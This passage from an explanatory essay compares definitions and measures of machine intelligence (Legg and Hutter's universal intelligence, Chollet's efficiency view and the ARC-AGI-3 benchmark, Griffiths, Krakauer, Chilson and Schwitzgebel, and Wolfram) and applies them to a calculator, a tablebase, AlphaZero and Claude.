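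Scoring a program by the share of people it outperforms also puts a ceiling on its score. A program that beats everyone in the sample gets 100 per cent, whether it beats them narrowly or by a factor of a million. A calculator would get 100 per cent on any arithmetic task, though it would fail nearly everything else.

Another problem is that a language model may have a calculator built in. Burnell and colleagues prefer to test the whole system with its tools, partly because companies often don't disclose its components. They admit that this is like concluding that a person becomes more intelligent when handed a calculator. Their partial remedy is to give the people in the comparison the same tools.

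Burnell and colleagues also admit that AI systems already have some abilities that people lack. Some perceive the world with lidar, which measures distances with laser pulses, and some generate images directly. Language models take in text without seeing, hearing or touching it. The framework measures this last ability, but requires only that an AGI understand a text at least as well as a person who reads it. Burnell and colleagues leave abilities with no human counterpart to later versions of the framework.

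### Any goal, in any environment

Shane Legg, one of the researchers behind the DeepMind framework, and Marcus Hutter wanted a definition of intelligence that didn't depend on people. They define it as an agent's general ability to achieve goals in a wide range of environments. An agent is anything that acts, and an environment is whatever it acts on, such as a game or a maze. After each action, the environment returns an observation and a reward, a number showing how well the agent is doing. The agent can learn from rewards without understanding instructions, as a dog learns a trick from treats.

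Their formula adds up how well the agent does everywhere:

Υ(π) = Σ 2^(−K(μ)) × V(π, μ)

- π is the agent, and μ is an environment.
- V(π, μ) is the total reward that the agent can expect to collect in that environment.
- K(μ) is the environment's complexity, which is the length in bits of the shortest program that describes it. A trillion zeros in a row have a low complexity because a very short program can print them. A long random string usually has no description much shorter than itself.
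- 2^(−K(μ)) is the weight of the environment, which halves with every extra bit of complexity.
- Σ means adding up the results for all environments that a computer could simulate and that never give more than 1 unit of reward in total.
- Υ, the Greek letter upsilon, is the agent's universal intelligence.

Simple environments get more weight because of Occam's razor, the principle of preferring the simplest explanation that fits the facts. Intelligence tests for people already rely on it. Most people asked to continue 2, 4, 6, 8 answer 10. But the formula 2k⁴ − 20k³ + 70k² − 98k + 48 also gives 2, 4, 6 and 8 when k is 1, 2, 3 and 4, and it gives 58 when k is 5. Testers mark 10 as correct only because its rule is simpler.

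Two small games, adapted from the paper, show how the sum works. In each, the agent presses left or right every turn. In the alternating game, it gets a reward of 2^(−k) in turn k if it presses a different button from the one it pressed the turn before. An agent that always alternates collects ¼ + ⅛ + … = ½.

The other game has a playground slide. At the bottom, the agent can press left to rest, which earns a sixteenth of 2^(−k), or right to climb, which earns nothing. After climbing, it slides down on the next turn, whichever button it presses, and earns the full 2^(−k). Resting for ever earns 1/16 in total, while climbing at every opportunity earns ¼ + 1/16 + … = ⅓.

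Suppose that the shortest program for the alternating game has 3 bits and the one for the slide has 5. (Real ones would be much longer.) The weights are then ⅛ and 1/32. One agent is a short-sighted learner that always chooses the biggest immediate reward, and the other stubbornly presses right. Leaving out the turns that the learner needs for learning, they compare as follows:

| Agent | Alternating game | Slide | Weighted total |
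|---|---|---|---|
| Short-sighted learner | ½ | 1/16 | ⅛ × ½ + 1/32 × 1/16 ≈ 0.064 |
| Always presses right | 0 | ⅓ | ⅛ × 0 + 1/32 × ⅓ ≈ 0.010 |

The learner scores higher because it does well in the simpler game. But an agent that blindly presses right, left, right, left would get the maximum score in both. Two environments are far too few to tell intelligence from a lucky habit, so the real sum includes infinitely many.

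Legg and Hutter rate Deep Blue, the computer that beat the world chess champion in 1997, very low by this measure, below a simple program that only records which action brought reward after each observation. Deep Blue does very well in one complicated environment, which has little weight in the measure, but can't exploit even trivial patterns elsewhere. The same is true of the calculator and the tablebase.

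AlphaZero's rating depends on what counts as the agent. A network trained on chess can only play chess. The training method can learn three games, so AlphaZero rates higher if the agent includes its training. Still, someone has to give it the rules, while Legg and Hutter's agent has to discover them. Claude can work on many kinds of problems and would almost certainly rate above the other three programs.

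Legg and Hutter's definition leaves open whether people would score highest, which definitions based on human faculties can't do. Legg and Hutter expect a person to do well in very simple environments, but the human brain is specialised for information from human senses, and they don't know how it would compare with a good learning algorithm in complicated environments.

### What counts as simple?

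Nobody can calculate universal intelligence. To be certain that a program is the shortest one that describes an environment, someone would have to know what all the shorter programs do. Some of these may run for ever, and Turing proved that there is no general way to tell which. Legg and Hutter accept this and say that they are offering a definition, not a test. They compare it to randomness. Statisticians have a clear idea of what randomness means, even though they can check a sequence of digits for many patterns but not for every possible one.

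A practical test could use a sample of environments and a complexity measure that also counts a program's running time, which makes the measure computable. José Hernández-Orallo's C-Test does something similar with letter sequences. In an item of complexity 9, the letters a, d, g, j continue with m. In an item of complexity 12, the letters a, a, z, c, y, e, x continue with g, because two sequences alternate. The test gave sensible results for people, but it only requires them to predict patterns, not to act.

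The other serious objection is about the reference machine, which is in effect the programming language that determines how long each description is. Translating from one language to another adds at most a fixed number of bits, the length of the translating program. That sounds harmless, but ten bits change a weight by a factor of about 1,000. In the example, suppose that another language needs 5 bits for the alternating game and 3 for the slide:

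Short-sighted learner: 1/32 × ½ + ⅛ × 1/16 ≈ 0.023

Always presses right: 1/32 × 0 + ⅛ × ⅓ ≈ 0.042

The stubborn agent now ranks as the more intelligent one, though neither agent has changed. Legg and Hutter acknowledge that the choice of reference machine can affect rankings. They expect it to matter little for highly intelligent machines, as long as the reference machine is simple, but they hadn't found an elegant way to settle which one to use, so people still have to decide what counts as simple.

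They are much less troubled by Block's look-up table. If a table of answers let a machine succeed in a huge range of environments, they would call the machine intelligent, however it worked. They also give no credit for efficiency. If a rat could learn and solve problems as well as a person, they argue, nobody would consider the rat more intelligent just because it had a smaller brain.

### Skill for experience

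François Chollet, a computer scientist, thinks that efficiency is the whole point. Chollet (2019), in *On the Measure of Intelligence*, argues that skill is only what intelligence produces. Developers can "buy" as much skill as they like at a task they know in advance, by building in knowledge or supplying more training data. He therefore defines intelligence as the efficiency with which a system acquires new skills. Very roughly:

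intelligence ≈ skill gained at new tasks ÷ (prior knowledge + experience)

The full definition also gives more credit for tasks that are less like anything the system has met before.

The calculator and the tablebase never gain any skill, so they have no intelligence by this measure. All their ability comes from knowledge people put in or calculations people set up. AlphaZero does learn, and starts with little more than the rules, but it needs an enormous amount of practice. Its predecessor, AlphaGo Zero, played more games of Go in its first three days of training than a person playing ten a day would play in 1,300 years.

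Chollet considers a human standard "necessary" and rejects Legg and Hutter's attempt to do without one. He compares intelligence to physical fitness. A fit person can run, swim and climb, and people who do well at one of these tend to do well at the others, but no amount of fitness would let a person survive on the surface of Venus. Human reasoning is specialised too. People are good at finding the shortest route through a few points on a map, but when asked for the longest route, they do worse than a simple rule that always goes to the farthest unvisited point. Chollet concludes that any measure of intelligence needs a stated range of tasks, and that the tasks relevant to people are the only range anyone can sensibly assess for now. He accepts that a machine could have a wider range or learn more efficiently than people do.

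The dialogue *On a Measure of Intelligence* (2024) accepts that learning efficiently is a sign of intelligence but questions whether that is all people mean by the word. A mathematician who learned slowly but now solves problems that defeat everyone else would seem intelligent to most people.

### Games without instructions

Chollet co-founded the ARC Prize Foundation, which builds tests around his definition. Its paper *ARC-AGI-3* (2026) describes 135 small games on a grid of coloured squares. Nobody tells the player the rules or the aim. The designers left out words, numbers and familiar symbols so that players would have to rely on very basic knowledge, such as the fact that objects continue to exist and can collide.

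The score for each level depends on how many actions the player takes:

level score = (actions taken by the baseline person ÷ actions taken by the program)²

If the person needs 10 actions and the program needs 20, the program scores 25 per cent. If it needs 100, it scores 1 per cent. A program that needs fewer actions than the person earns a little extra credit. Later levels count for more. In a game with five levels, the first is worth a fifteenth of the total.

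When the foundation launched the test in March 2026, the leading language models scored between 0.1 and 0.5 per cent. These numbers look worse than they are. A program that finished only the first level of every game, and took three times as many actions as a person, would score

1/15 × (1/3)² ≈ 0.7 per cent

The human standard is also higher than it looks. The foundation reports that people can solve all of the games, by which it means that at least two of the ten people who tried each game finished it. Its baseline number of actions comes only from players who completed the level. An ordinary person who tried every game would therefore score less than 100 per cent, perhaps much less.

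The models improved quickly. The foundation reported a score of 30.2 per cent in *Claude Opus 5* in July, and 62.7 per cent in *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* in September. On the same day as the September report, it also measured GPT-6 Astra at 99.9 per cent.

The two scores for GPT-6 Astra differ because of the harness, the software that connects a model to the game and controls the information it receives each turn. The lower score comes from a standard harness that doesn't favour any company's model. For the higher score, the foundation used OpenAI's features for managing the model's context. A game can last hundreds of turns, and language models often use long records poorly, so better context management probably explains much of the difference. The foundation uses 62.7 per cent to compare GPT-6 Astra with other models and doesn't claim that it is an AGI.

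Earlier experiments show why the foundation is wary of harnesses. A harness that researchers designed by hand raised Claude Opus 4.6's score on a version of one game from 0.0 to 97.1 per cent, but on another game the model scored 0.0 per cent with or without it. The model could evidently play the first game once people supplied a suitable strategy, so the score measured their intelligence as well as the model's. A general way of managing notes is different because it might help with any long task, but the people who set the human standard used no outside tools.

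Specialised programs can also do better than general ones. *The ARC of Progress towards AGI* (2026), a survey, reports that the best system before the benchmark's full launch, a small convolutional network trained by reinforcement learning, scored 12.58 per cent on an early version. That was far above the large language models' first scores in March, though the games were different.

A more basic difficulty is that the test counts only the experience a model gains during a game, while Chollet's definition also counts all earlier experience. A model may need few actions in a new game because it is good at learning or because it has practised on thousands of similar games. The foundation believes that such practice spoiled its two earlier tests. It noticed that Google's Gemini 3 used the right code for translating the test's numbers into colours, although nobody had given it the code. To prevent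 a repeat, the foundation kept most of the new games private and made them unlike the public ones. But companies rarely disclose what they train on, so outsiders cannot tell how much of the rise from 0.5 to 62.7 per cent came from better learning rather than more practice.

### Do limits make people intelligent?

People learn from a few examples, break problems into parts and teach one another. *Understanding Human Intelligence through Human Limitations* (Griffiths, 2020) explains these abilities as ways of coping with limits on time, computation and communication.

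A human life lasts less than a million hours, and people have to learn some things quickly. Someone who needed thousands of examples to recognize a tiger would not survive long enough to see them. People can learn from so few examples because they start with strong assumptions about how the world works. When a program needs more data, its developers can often collect it.

Each person also has only one brain, so it helps to divide a problem into stages. A Rubik's cube can be solved from any position in at most 20 moves, but the fastest human methods take around 50. Solvers memorise a few dozen to a few hundred short sequences and aim for intermediate goals, such as completing one side. The whole method fits in a booklet, whereas a computer may have to search a great deal to find the shortest solution. Griffiths argues that a system with enough computing power wouldn't need intermediate goals.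 This may be why experts found some moves by Go programs so alien, since the programs had chosen them for a slight advantage many moves later.

Because people can't copy what is in their brains, they have developed language, teaching, writing and institutions such as scientific journals. Machines don't need these in the same way. If one robot were destroyed, another could still use everything the first had learned, provided the first had already sent off its data.

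Krakauer and colleagues go further and define intelligence as this economy. An intelligent system does "more with less" by solving many different problems quickly and with little effort, using a few ideas that it can easily adapt. One of their examples is the inverse square law. Gravity falls to a quarter of its strength when the distance doubles, and so do the force between electric charges and the intensity of sound spreading out from a source. Someone who understands the law in one case can apply it to the others.

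A calculator contains several efficient methods, but it can't notice that two of them are alike or change one to make a new one. Krakauer and colleagues therefore call it capable but not intelligent. Many good mathematicians are poor at arithmetic, and their intelligence lies in seeing what different problems have in common. People can also pass on an idea in a sentence. Both monkeys and humans can learn by trial and error which symbols belong together in which context, but a person can learn it from an explanation in minutes.

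Krakauer and colleagues think that language models have emergent capabilities at best, and that nobody has shown that they have emergent intelligence. In their terms, the models do "more with more". The first version of the Riemann proof, which was mostly waste, seems to fit this description. Yet Claude reached it partly by combining methods from different areas, which is close to what Krakauer and colleagues mean by analogy. Claude also worked with mathematicians and engineers to remove the waste, but nobody has determined how much of the reduction was due to them.

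Griffiths accepts that this describes human intelligence and needn't apply to machines. A system without human limits might lack some of the traits people associate with intelligence, but he would still call it intelligent in a different way. He expects machines to need human-like abilities only where they face similar limits, for example when they have to adapt to a new user after a few interactions or work in a science with very little data. If the definition of intelligence includes economy, a program that solves every problem people can solve, but with a billion times the effort, isn't intelligent. That conclusion would follow from how the word is defined and wouldn't describe what the program can do.

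Any machine needs some economy, though. Even a computer at the limits of physics couldn't check every combination of 200 numbers in a day, so an agent that faces many kinds of problem needs rules that cover more than one case. How much economy it needs depends on its resources. The requirement that its ideas fit into a few sentences is much more human, and comes from how slowly people talk and read.

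The energy part of the definition is awkward as well. A language model probably uses less energy than a person's brain to draft a page, but far more to learn how. Krakauer and colleagues would have to decide whether to count the energy used in training and, if so, how many copies of the model to divide it among.

### Strange intelligence

The philosopher Susan Schneider uses the term "savant systems" for AI that far exceeds people in some respects and falls well short of them in others. Chilson and Schwitzgebel (2026) build on her idea in *Artificial Intelligence as Strange Intelligence*, calling human intelligence "familiar" and AI's "strange". An intelligence of any level is familiar if it works or behaves like that of the people judging it, and strange if it doesn't.

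They reject the common picture in which AI climbs a single scale from narrow ability to human level and then beyond it. Any such scale has to combine many abilities into one number, and there is no correct way to weight them. Suppose that a person scores 50 in both mathematics and social understanding, while a program scores 90 in mathematics and 20 in social understanding:

| Weight of mathematics | Weight of social understanding | Person | Program |
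|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 50% | 50 | 55 |
| 30% | 70% | 50 | 41 |

In the first row, the program is more intelligent than the person, but in the second it is less intelligent. If it were better at both, no weighting could put the person ahead, so some comparisons don't depend on the choice of weighting. But AI systems and people nearly always have different strengths.

A single number measures intelligence better in people than in machines because people's abilities tend to go together. Someone who is good at one kind of test question is usually good at others, so an IQ test can predict how they will do at school. A program might have been built only to answer such questions and be useless at everything else, so a high IQ score is much weaker evidence of what else it can do.

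Chilson and Schwitzgebel also warn against judging a system by one absurd mistake. Changes to a photograph that are too small for people to notice can make an image program name the wrong object. They cite Andrew Ilyas and colleagues, who found that such programs were responding consistently to real features of the picture that people can't see. Optical illusions fool people just as reliably, but nobody concludes from this that people lack general intelligence.

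This is fair for a single mistake, but a pattern of mistakes can reveal more. KataGo's repeated losses to new versions of the ring attack suggest that it lacks a general idea that people pick up easily.

Judged by what machines do well, human abilities would look just as uneven. People understand a crowded room at a glance but can't hold a ten-digit number in mind while doing something else. Chilson and Schwitzgebel still define intelligence, as the capacity to use information to achieve goals, and call it more general the wider the range of goals and environments. This is close to Legg and Hutter's idea, but they don't claim that performance across them can be added up into a single score.

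Stephen Wolfram, a physicist and computer scientist, doubts that intelligence has a general definition. In *A New Kind of Science* (2002), he finds some of the usual signs of intelligence in things that no one would call intelligent. The channel that water carves into rock is a kind of memory, because it lasts and affects where the water flows later. A fluid moving round an obstacle settles into a pattern that wastes less energy, which is a kind of adaptation. He guesses that any workable definition will depend on particular details of human intelligence. Attempts to define life have run into similar trouble.

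His examples are a good argument against any simple checklist, but a weaker one against a definition that allows degrees of intelligence. Flowing water can't use its channel to pursue different goals at different times, so it would rate extremely low on Legg and Hutter's measure. His guess about workable definitions, however, has held up well so far. The Turing test uses human judges, the DeepMind framework uses human faculties, and ARC-AGI-3 counts the actions of human players. Legg and Hutter's definition doesn't rely on humans in any of these ways, but nobody can compute it.

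The choice of definition should therefore depend on what a person wants to know. Human faculties are the right standard for deciding whether a machine could take over everything a person does. Efficiency matters more for predicting how a machine will cope with something new. Finding out whether it exceeds the human brain at a particular task requires only a fair comparison on that task, not a definition of intelligence.

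The table applies the definitions to the four programs. Nobody has formally tested all four in these ways, so most entries are judgements based on what the programs can do.

| Definition | Human standard? | Calculator | Tablebase | AlphaZero | Claude |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Passes for a person in conversation | Yes | No | No | No | Perhaps, if it hides what it can do |
| Matches an educated adult in ten abilities | Yes | No | No | No | Not shown; its mathematics counts for only a tenth |
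| Compares well with a sample of adults in ten faculties | Yes | No | No | No | Probably uneven |
| Achieves goals in all computable environments | No | Very low | Very low | Low, but higher if its training counts | Probably the highest of the four |
| Gains new skills from little knowledge and experience | Yes | None | None | Some, after millions of games | Quick with new tasks, after vast training |
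| Does more with less | Modelled on people | Capable, not intelligent | Capable, not intelligent | Capable; intelligence not shown | Capable; intelligence disputed |
| Uses information to achieve many kinds of goal, with no single scale | No | Extremely narrow | Extremely narrow | Narrow and strange | Broad and strange |
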